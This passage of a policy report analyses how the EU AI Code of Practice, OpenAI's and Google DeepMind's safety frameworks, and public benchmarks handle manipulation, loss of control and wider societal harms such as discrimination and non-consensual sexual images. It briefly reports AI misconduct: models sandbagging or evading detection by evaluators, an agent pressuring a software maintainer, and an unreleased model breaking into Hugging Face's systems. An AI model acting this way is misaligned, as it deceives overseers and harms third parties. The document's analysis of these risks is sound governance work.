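There are reasonable replies to each of these points. People already choose to talk to chatbots, so a company that wanted to influence them wouldn't need to find an audience. Each conversation may have a small lasting effect, but people have many conversations, and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up. Researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Competition doesn't help if both parties depend on the same few developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. In a close election, 24,000 votes can be enough to decide the result.

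The sceptics are probably right about outside campaigns that have to attract voters to an unfamiliar chatbot. Their argument is weaker for an assistant that half the country already uses, because reaching voters is mostly no longer an obstacle. That case is rarer, because the developer, or someone who can influence it, has to want to sway voters.

### Why a risk tier is hard to set

The Code's risk tiers are based mainly on what a model can do, but testing the model can provide only one of the three percentages in the example above. Doubling the model's persuasiveness doubles the number of votes, while moving from the reluctant public to the popular app multiplies it by fifty. A tier based on ability alone would treat the reluctant public and the popular app as the same risk.

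A provider might define a tier by a number of points on an opinion scale, but that number depends on the issue, the country and what the control group did. A comparison with people is easier to understand. The obvious choice is a model that persuades better than trained experts, but Hackenburg and colleagues had already tested such models by May 2026. A provider whose models perform similarly would still need a higher tier, defined by something beyond expert performance.

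It isn't clear what a threshold for persuasion would be. In biology, a threshold can correspond to a recognisable event, such as a novice completing a step that used to require a specialist. Persuasion has no obvious equivalent, since each extra point means only that a few more people are persuaded. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded in one conversation, and a provider could set its top tier above that limit, which would comply with the wording but never require the provider to act.

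Lasting effects would be a better basis for risk tiers. A provider could test whether a model still shifts opinion by, say, 5 points after six months, well above the 1.9 points measured so far. It could also vary its tiers by reach, so that the same level of ability would require stronger safeguards in an app with 100 million users than in a tool for programmers. The Code allows providers to set tiers this way.

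### Which tests would satisfy the Code

Under the Code, evaluations should have internal validity (the result is true of the test), external validity (it also holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives advice on all three for studies with people and for benchmarks. None of the designs described here does well on all three.

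Randomised experiments have the strongest internal validity, but the choice of control can still make their results misleading. In the DeepMind study, the model looked least effective on health, but the cards the control group read were also unusually persuasive in that domain, which may explain part of the difference.

External validity is the main weakness of every design except monitoring. Results from one country often don't hold in another. Of the 24 comparisons that Akbulut and colleagues made between India and the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. The main experiments took place in the UK, the US, Canada, India and Poland, and only Poland is in the EU. A provider that wants to assess the risk to European voters therefore has little relevant evidence unless it runs its own trials.

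Tests with simulated users are easier to reproduce than experiments with people, as long as the model versions remain available. Some data from experiments with people also has to stay private. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data and code behind their 2026 results but only 24 of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with how much each person was persuaded could be used to train more persuasive models.

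The Code also requires testers to draw out a model's full abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the methods must match what a likely misuser could do. For manipulation, that would mean testing with the best persuasive prompts, with the reply-selection method described above, and with different prompts for opinions and for actions.

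A serious assessment would probably combine these methods. It would start with a preregistered experiment in several EU countries that measures both beliefs and behaviour, and it would count manipulative techniques in the same conversations. The provider could then test smaller updates on simulated users, once it had compared their results with those from real people. Monitoring would measure reach. This is expensive, though not by the standards of companies that train these models. Time is the bigger problem, because an outside evaluation of a few weeks cannot measure whether an effect lasts six months. A provider would have to estimate how long effects last from an earlier model and correct the estimate after release.

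## What developers' own frameworks cover

Even a good test of manipulation has little effect unless a company has already decided to run it and act on the result. Developers record these decisions in their frameworks, and two of the largest have made opposite changes on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, although all three drafts of the Code published by then had made manipulation a mandatory risk. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, after the final Code was published.

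### OpenAI's two documents and Google DeepMind's one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on the most severe dangers. It dates from 15 April 2025 and replaced a first version from December 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026 and described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. The full Safety and Security Framework is not public.

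Google DeepMind has one document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company has published four versions since May 2024, and only the latest, of 17 April 2026, came out without a press release.

| Framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control or automated AI research | Manipulation | Wider harm to society |
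|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own policy, December 2023 | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds for autonomy | Thresholds for persuasion | No category |
| OpenAI's own policy, April 2025 | Two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons; nuclear and radiological under research only | Two thresholds | Two thresholds for AI self-improvement; autonomy and evasion of safeguards under research only | No category | No category |
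| OpenAI's legal document, May 2026 | Three tiers, mainly biological and chemical | Three tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Named as a risk, but without tiers | No category |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | One critical level and one lower level | One critical level | Two critical levels for AI research; one lower level for stealth | One critical level, exploratory | No category |

OpenAI's legal document names the Code's four specified risks as its categories of systemic risk. Google DeepMind also names four areas, with AI research and misalignment in place of loss of control. Both companies describe a broad search for risks, which is relevant to the Code's open-ended search. Google DeepMind considers capabilities, propensities and affordances, terms also used in the Code's Appendix 1.3, and OpenAI draws on advice from academics, governments and the European Commission.

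If either company's search has identified a fifth systemic risk, these documents do not include it. A company may have recorded in a Model Report that it considered and rejected discrimination or emotional dependence as a systemic risk, but neither framework explains such a decision. Google DeepMind refers generally to its AI Principles and other responsibility practices for risks outside its framework.

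Evidence on other developers is older. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with one another, not with the Code. The dangers that all three covered included biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Only OpenAI's framework also covered persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the April 2025 revision, praised the first version for including persuasion and noted that similar frameworks at other companies did not.

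Companies have revised their policies since METR compared them, so the comparison can't show whether Anthropic covers manipulation today. It also left out xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has written a separate legal document for the Californian law, and Google DeepMind's framework links to Anthropic's document.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Under OpenAI's first framework, a model would have reached the Critical level for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. In a 7 February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion beside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and autonomy, but said it was revising the framework. Just over two months later, it removed the persuasion category.

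The new version has Tracked Categories and Research Categories. OpenAI tests for Tracked Categories before each relevant release, and it must have safeguards ready when a model reaches a threshold. Research Categories are areas that could contribute to severe harm but that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously or treat as a direct danger. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for them.

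OpenAI requires a risk to meet five criteria before it becomes a Tracked Category, and says Meta's framework partly inspired them. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the risks did not fit these criteria, many of them needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level", and it had other ways to deal with them. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), cites the company's Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

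OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each criterion, but its definition of severe harm probably decided the matter. Someone could use a chatbot to swing a national election without killing anybody, and nobody could reliably estimate the damage in money. The Code lists democratic processes among its protected interests, so the same event counts as a systemic risk under the Code even if nobody dies. A manipulative campaign could occasionally meet OpenAI's definition too, for instance if it persuaded enough people to refuse treatment during an epidemic.

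The other criteria are weaker grounds for exclusion. Researchers can measure how far a model changes opinions, though not yet how much harm results. Propaganda is much older than AI, but OpenAI's test of "net new" takes scale and cost into account, and holding a million private conversations in 2021 would have required a huge number of canvassers. The evidence on the last criterion is mixed. Most of the effect on opinions fades within months, but a country can't easily rerun an election held before then.

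Even if persuasion fails the criteria, OpenAI could have made it a Research Category. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities there because it can't fully study weapons development without classified information. It gave no separate reason for also leaving persuasion out of that group. The critical essay considers this the only unacceptable change in the revision. It accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but argues that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility.

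The old Critical threshold partly supports the critic's case. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could presumably talk a laboratory technician into handing over a pathogen, or an engineer into switching off a safeguard. It would then be a route to the harms OpenAI does track. However, no published experiment suggests that a model is near that level. Leading models beat professional canvassers by about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

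The same revision also affects persuasion in a less visible way. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, although he was "overall happy" to see an update. Post-training affects persuasiveness more than model size does, so a fine-tuned version could be more persuasive than the original model.

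OpenAI has since announced another revision. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in August the company concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, but does not mention persuasion. These priorities are understandable after such an incident, but they give little reason to expect the persuasion category to return.

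### What OpenAI wrote for the regulators

For weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows that the Code changed the company's vocabulary more than its practice. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons describes a model that gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. That description appears almost word for word as Tier 2 of the Framework, and the Critical threshold becomes Tier 3. The cyber thresholds carry over in the same way. OpenAI added a Tier 1 for weaker models in both categories.

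OpenAI's own policy and the legal document differ more on loss of control. The policy has thresholds for self-improvement but keeps autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and the undermining of safeguards as Research Categories. The legal document combines these into three tiers. A Tier 2 model, for example, can do the work of an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably avoid detection across a range of evaluation methods. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

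OpenAI's framework has a heading for harmful manipulation under "Risk tiers" but defines no tiers for it. OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area" and warns that it may change substantially. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. This is odd, given that OpenAI had thresholds for persuasion from December 2023 to April 2025.

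OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for every specified risk. OpenAI is in effect claiming the flexibility that the drafters reserved for risks other than the four specified ones. Because OpenAI decides whether to release a model by reviewing the tiers for each category, it is unclear how it concludes that a new model's manipulation risk is acceptable.

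In OpenAI's defence, the unpublished European document may contain more than the summary, and the company published the summary during the Commission's good-faith year, which ended on 2 August 2026. OpenAI also promises to review the document at least every 12 months, and an honest review would have to address the missing tiers. It also promises to write a remediation plan for any failure to follow the Code.

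It argues that monitoring after deployment addresses many of these risks better than testing beforehand. This is partly right, since only monitoring can show how many people a campaign reaches.

But monitoring starts after the model is released, so it can't inform the release decision. The Code requires it in addition to model evaluations.

OpenAI's definition suits its preference for monitoring. It covers "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. "Strategic distortion" comes from the Code, but OpenAI omits the Code's mention of high-stakes decision-makers. Deceiving one finance minister by posing as a colleague is not a coordinated campaign to manipulate public opinion, although the definition could still cover it because it introduces its examples with "including".

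Elsewhere, OpenAI's policies cover manipulation of individuals under another name. Long-range Autonomy, one of the Research Categories, covers a model that carries out an attack without human direction, with "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information. The agent that pressured a software maintainer would fit there better than under OpenAI's definition of manipulation. If OpenAI tests for such behaviour, it will probably do so in its work on autonomy and cyberattacks rather than in experiments on persuasion.

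The document also confirms that companies intend to use the Code's lighter route for "similarly safe or safer" models. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the Model Report for each of its most capable models, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, its capabilities haven't materially changed, or OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

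Google DeepMind's framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without extra safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation on 22 September. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches this level if it could, by interacting with people, "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

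The core wording has stayed the same since Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted it. A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for the risk, including work with human participants.

Google DeepMind gave the risk the same name as the Code did, ten weeks after the Code's final text came out. Google has signed the Code, so the timing suggests that the European list played a part. In its announcement, the company instead cited its work with outside experts and what it learned from applying earlier versions of its framework. Both explanations could be true, and the size of the study by Akbulut and colleagues clearly shows that the company's interest in measuring manipulation is more than a formality.

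Several parts of the definition make the level harder to reach than it first appears:

- **Beliefs and behaviour.** The Code refers to beliefs *or* behaviour. Read literally, Google DeepMind's version needs both. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the models that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led most people to act.
- **Identified contexts.** The company decides which contexts are high-stakes. The Gemini study covered public policy, investment and health.
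- **Additional harm.** Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI, so whatever human campaigners already achieve doesn't count.
- **Misuse.** The level belongs to the part of the framework on threat actors who misuse a model. If a model manipulates people on its own initiative, that belongs to the rules on misalignment. If Google itself tuned a chatbot to keep lonely users talking, neither part would clearly apply.

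The definition contains no number. The framework provides for "alert thresholds", which may use test results and should warn the company before a model reaches a critical level, but it doesn't state any for manipulation. Google DeepMind therefore satisfies the Code's requirement for measurable tiers only if it has set such figures internally.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model reaches the critical level, the company must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before the company releases the model. The same rules apply to CBRN and cyber.

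The recommended protection against theft of the model is also the same, a level meant to withstand insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google DeepMind gives different reasons for it in each case. For manipulation, it argues against stricter and more expensive security because the harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself. Those points are reasonable for stolen models, but they depend on somebody noticing a manipulation campaign in time.

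Two other provisions could weaken the threshold. After a new model's first release, the company repeats the full assessment only if a later version has materially greater capabilities. It judges this by the model's size, origin, type of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, and it may also run short versions of its risk tests. An update that made a model more persuasive without improving its reasoning could be released without a full assessment, unless one of those short tests measured persuasion.

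The framework also lets the company consider whether competitors' models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, on the reasoning that one more such model would then add little risk. That situation might be rare for weapons but may be normal for persuasion, since researchers have made a small open model about as persuasive as a commercial one. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that it wants to accept arguments based on competitors' behaviour only in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI's policy has a similar clause but requires the company to confirm the competitor's release rigorously, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

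The threshold remains tentative. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory when it presented the Gemini study in March 2026, and the April framework repeats that research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent". The study gives the company measurements but does not establish how they relate to the threshold. Changing participants' opinions in an experiment that ended with researchers explaining its purpose falls short of causing harm at severe scale. The company has to decide how large an effect would be too large, and the public documents don't show whether it has.

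If Google DeepMind trained a model whose effect on political opinions no longer faded after a few months, its evaluators would have to compare the model with the critical level, and a bad result could delay the release. Neither of OpenAI's documents sets a level that such a model could reach. OpenAI's staff might well notice the result and worry about it, but the company has made no public commitment about what it would do next.

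### Three ways to leave a risk out

Critics often say that a framework "omits" a risk, which can mean different things. Sometimes it means that the company has no category for the risk and refers to no other policy on it. Concentration of power is an example. The Code includes it among the possible systemic risks, but neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's framework has a category for it.

OpenAI deals with political persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views and by investigating influence operations. These measures may prevent more harm than a laboratory threshold would. But usage rules don't help the company find out what its model can do, and a dishonest consultancy will hide how it uses the model.

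OpenAI also includes its support for standards and state laws on the origin of AI-generated content in its response to persuasion. These measures would help people recognise fake videos. They would probably do less to counter persuasive arguments, because researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

In other cases a company studies a risk without attaching a threshold to the results. OpenAI says it continues to study models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, and to work on preventing bias, all outside its framework. Google DeepMind measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques, but its critical level concerns only what a model is capable of. Using such techniques more often would not bring the model closer to the threshold unless it also became better at changing minds.

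OpenAI still addresses manipulation, and its work on misuse may be better than that of a competitor with more thresholds. But it has given up its advance commitment to a threshold for manipulation. Without one, managers can read a worrying result just before a launch and decide that it isn't worrying enough.

### Is a threshold for manipulation worth having?

The best argument against a numerical threshold for manipulation is that persuasion, unlike help with making a pathogen, increases gradually and has no recognisable turning point. A company that invents a number may focus on staying below it and neglect more important questions, such as who is using the model.

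There is also a case for keeping frameworks short. OpenAI wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and its safety staff have limited time. If one document covered every harm, a threshold for mass-casualty weapons might look like just another compliance item.

Yet the right threshold is uncertain for most of these categories. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory and OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but both companies published them. OpenAI therefore has to explain why it considers manipulation too immature for even a provisional tier, but not a model's ability to deceive its overseers. Persuasion being gradual doesn't explain the difference either, because autonomy is also gradual.

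METR's example framework for a hypothetical developer covers all four specified risks, which shows that a company could at least write the missing section. For each systemic risk, the November 2025 edition sets out risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, how the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and when it may reach the higher tiers. METR stated in an earlier edition that the example did not represent its view of an ideal framework and that nobody had reviewed it for legal compliance. No company is bound by the example's thresholds, so it can't show whether they would lead to better decisions.

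A provisional tier would be useful even if it only required a company to run the same test on each new model and explain the result. If the tier also took account of a model's reach, OpenAI could combine it with the approach it prefers, which is monitoring how people use its models.

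## Testing for wider harms to society

Tests for the four specified risks mostly measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, but many wider harms come from ordinary use. An employer who wants to hire fairly can still discriminate because of a model, and a lonely user can come to depend on a chatbot that nobody designed to make users dependent. Testing the model alone captures only part of these wider harms. It captures a large part of the harm from sexual images made without consent, but almost none of the harm from concentration of power.

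### How far a test of the model can go

Evaluators can measure discrimination in a model quite directly. Suppose they give a model 1,000 CVs with typically Dutch names, then the same CVs with typically Turkish names. If the model recommends 42 per cent of the first set for interview and 38 per cent of the second, the gap is due to either the names or chance.

*EU-Agent-Bench* applies a similar idea to agents. It gives an agent harmless requests that could be carried out lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection and discrimination. It then compares the agent's actions with a rubric that cites the relevant EU law, and tests whether adding the law to the agent's instructions improves compliance. This is closer to the AI Act's concept of fundamental rights than a quiz about stereotypes, because an agent fails by acting unlawfully and not just by giving an offensive answer.

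Neither test measures how many people miss out on a job, which depends on the employer's instructions, whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications, and how many employers use the same model. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 30 per cent chance of rejection at each of five firms. If the firms judge her independently, all five reject her about 0.24 per cent of the time. If they all rely on one model that always gives her the same result, all five reject her 30 per cent of the time. The model's bias could be the same in both cases.

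To test for harm to mental health, evaluators can simulate a user who becomes more convinced over fifty messages that his neighbours are spying on him, then count how often the model agrees and how often it suggests that he talk to someone he trusts. This measures the model's behaviour but not whether a real person gets worse. The worst outcomes are also rare enough that a test can easily miss them. If one conversation in 100,000 contributes to a crisis, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a case, while a service with 100 million conversations a week would have about 1,000 cases a week.

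Much also depends on the app's design, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations, interrupts long sessions or sends reminders to come back. The Commission has examined app design under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the feed's "rabbit hole effect" appeared to break the law. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, the feed can repeatedly show material about sadness or body image to people who have watched similar videos, and one possible remedy is to stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok's feed isn't a general-purpose model, but a company that tuned a companion chatbot to keep people using it longer would create a similar problem, and testing the underlying model wouldn't reveal it.

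Model testing works best for sexual images made without consent, because evaluators can check directly whether a model produces such an image on request. They can submit photographs of consenting adults, ask the model to undress them, rephrase the request in many ways and count how often it complies. They can't do the same with children, because making sexual images of children is a crime in much of the world, so they have to infer the risk from refusals and from the tests with adults.

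The scale of the damage still depends on the product built around the model. At the end of 2025, X users could ask the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, and Grok published the results on the platform. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The surge began on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. The same model in a tool without photo uploads or public replies would probably have hurt far fewer people.

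Testing a model reveals less about concentration of power than about the other societal harms. An evaluator could ask a model which supplier a ministry should choose, swap the company names, and see whether the model favours its own developer. But most of the risk depends on contracts, market shares and how easily a government could change suppliers. Even an unbiased model could help concentrate power, because a few people could use it to do work that used to need the cooperation of thousands of officials. A provider knows who its customers are but has little reason to report that they depend on it too much, so competition authorities are better placed to judge that.

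### What public benchmarks cover

Companies often publish benchmark scores when they release a model. *Bench-2-CoP* took six benchmarks that are common in those releases, 194,955 questions in total, and matched each question to the capabilities and propensities in the Code. It used thirteen capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than in the final Code. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and the researchers then tested three language models on that sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most often, so they used it to label the rest. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

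The last column below gives the average share of each benchmark's relevant questions, so the largest benchmark doesn't dominate. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a question can have several labels.

| Category | Type | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (making things up) | Propensity | 104,640 | 61.62% |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 17.20% |
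| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 | 31.19% |
| Handling images, sound and text together | Capability | 9,502 | 7.86% |
| Using capabilities harmfully | Propensity | 1,857 | 12.35% |
| Lawlessness | Propensity | 1,353 | 0.78% |
| Long-term planning | Capability | 851 | 3.04% |
| Misalignment with human intent | Propensity | 813 | 0.16% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Capability | 642 | 0.93% |
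| Controlling physical systems | Capability | 277 | 0.15% |
| Using tools | Capability | 191 | 0.14% |
| Adaptive learning | Capability | 169 | 0.13% |
| Offensive cyber | Capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN | Capability | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking | Propensity | 15 | 0.10% |
| Self-reasoning | Capability | 11 | 0.23% |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading oversight; self-replication; AI research; collusion and conflict with other AI | Both | 0 | 0% |

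There are over 56,000 public test questions on discrimination, which the drafters took off the mandatory list, compared with 17 on CBRN and none on evading human oversight. On this evidence, a lack of tests can't be why the drafters left discrimination to the open-ended process.

The large number makes testing look better than it is, though. More than 96 per cent of the bias questions come from one benchmark, BBQ. A typical question describes two people, one of them old, and asks which one struggled with a phone when the text doesn't say. A model that picks the old person has relied on a stereotype. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view, and it can't show how a model would handle job applications. Most of the hallucination figure comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where the team counted a wrong answer as a hallucination even if the model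 just didn't know the answer.

None of the categories covers mental health, sexual images or concentration of power. "Power-seeking" refers to a model pursuing power for itself, which is a different danger from a few people gaining power by using models.

Among the four specified risks, the team put coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for CBRN, 0.8 per cent for cyber offence and 0.4 per cent for loss of control. But they counted hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 of the 171,846 questions counted under manipulation test a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. That total also adds up categories that can overlap, so the true coverage is probably lower.

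The team deliberately left out confidential and specialised evaluations, such as those by METR. Developers have their own tests for weapons and cyberattacks, so these gaps don't mean that nobody tests for those risks. A good BBQ score also doesn't mean that a company has assessed discrimination as a systemic risk. A European Commission (2025) summary of research on benchmarks warns that many fail to measure what they are supposed to measure, and that fairness and bias are particularly difficult.

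### Two attempts at better evidence

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a "dual trigger" for deciding which models carry systemic risk, with one trigger for general capability and another for harmful behaviour in safety benchmarks. Every general-purpose model would first take fairly cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, possibly using simulated conversations. Models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would then face more expensive tests.

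This would help with wider harms because models that behave badly would get attention even if their capabilities were modest. As an example, Vanschoren notes that many models fail on more than 10 per cent of the prompts in AILuminate, an existing set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve hazards.

But Vanschoren's second round of tests concentrates on the same four risks as the Code, and the study doesn't specify how badly a model would have to behave to set off the second trigger. It was also written before the final Code came out, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The larger problem is legal. The dual trigger would decide only which models fall under the rules, so a provider whose model qualified because of its biased answers could still leave bias out of its assessment.

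*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* came with working software, released in September 2026. It tested 18 models on 1,188 questions from its 19 benchmarks. Because the models may have seen the published questions in training, it scored them only on altered versions: four kinds of rewording, plus a simulated workplace with documents and pressure to finish a task. Safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when based on each model's worst answer to a question instead of the average.

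Harmful manipulation was the weakest of the four areas for seven of the nine developers. Its scores are also the least dependable, because rewriting a question changed the harm being tested more often than in any other area. The dashboard has no category for wider harms, so a model that screened applicants unfairly could still get a good grade. In a small survey, only 10 of 21 people who tried the dashboard reported understanding what its scores don't represent. Since the code and data are public, other researchers could add a fifth category, but they would first have to find suitable benchmarks.

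### Incident reports, platform law and a new ban

The Code also deals with some of these harms after they happen. Measure 9.3 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, and the same deadline applies to breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty to report holds whether or not the provider has identified the risk as systemic.

Outside reports reveal some harms to developers better than others. Families and journalists may alert a company to a suicide. An applicant whom a model has unfairly rejected will rarely know that a model was involved, so the developer is unlikely to hear about it. Concentration of power may never produce an incident to report.

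The DSA puts the duty on the platform instead. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists the risks at issue as illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before launching Grok's functions. Separately, it extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok.

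The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) was published with some findings from a study of X's risk reports. None of the three annual reports X had produced under the DSA assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Grok's maker, xAI, has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter and should therefore have considered child sexual abuse material, one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. xAI's Model Report should show how it did so, but the Code doesn't require xAI to publish the full report.

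Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that create sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers can't sell a system without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Evaluators therefore have to test whether the safeguards in the finished product work, which is a more practical question than whether the harm is specific to advanced models.

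The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaches of the rules on models. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. On the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services.

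The ban had a slow start. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible on the day it took effect, according to a Politico report relayed in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act. The ban also doesn't address discrimination in hiring, and the main rules on AI systems in that area don't apply until December 2027.

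### Can providers leave these harms out?

The final Code left the first decision on these harms with the provider, as critics of the March 2025 draft had feared. The DSA also relies on companies to assess themselves, and X's reports left out the feature that caused the scandal. This doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google would do the same, but it does show that a company with a legal duty to look for risks can still miss an obvious one in its report.

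No signatory seems to have published a Model Report summary that lists discrimination, mental-health harm, non-consensual sexual images or concentration of power as a systemic risk in its own right. This is weak evidence that signatories neglect these risks, because the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Defenders of the Code reply that rules for models are the wrong tool for harms that arise in products and institutions. They are largely right about concentration of power and partly right about dependence, where changing the app may do more good than changing the model. Their argument is much less convincing for sexual images, because the developer chooses the training data and decides what the model will refuse. If the developer releases the model openly, no later rule for apps will reach every copy.

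Discrimination falls in between, because the employer controls how it uses the model, but a developer can run the CV test once, while thousands of software firms would otherwise each have to repeat it. Leaving these harms to other laws doesn't end self-assessment, as the Grok case shows, and the DSA doesn't cover every chatbot.

Without adding these harms to the mandatory list, the AI Office could ask each provider to give a short reason for every example in Appendix 1.1 that it sets aside, with the result of a simple test where one exists. That would take far less work than a full evaluation. The Office evidently thinks some of these risks can be studied, since it has commissioned outside work on "sociotechnical" risks. For dependence and concentration of power, the most useful information would be figures that no benchmark produces, such as how many people use the model for hours a day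 and how many public bodies couldn't easily replace it.

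## What the AI Office tests, and who does the testing

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not seem to have published any tests of models. It has the legal power to run them, and since the start of the year it has been paying contractors to prepare them. The contracts cover the four specified risks and also "sociotechnical" risks, which the Code leaves providers to identify themselves. The Commission therefore wants to be able to test for more than it requires signatories to assess.

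### From a request for information to a fine

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the AI Office suspected that a new model was unusually good at changing voters' minds and that its developer had barely looked into this, it could ask for the developer's manipulation scenarios, its risk tiers and the results behind them. OpenAI, whose public documents define no tiers for manipulation, would have to show what it uses instead.

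Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if the provider's answers aren't good enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

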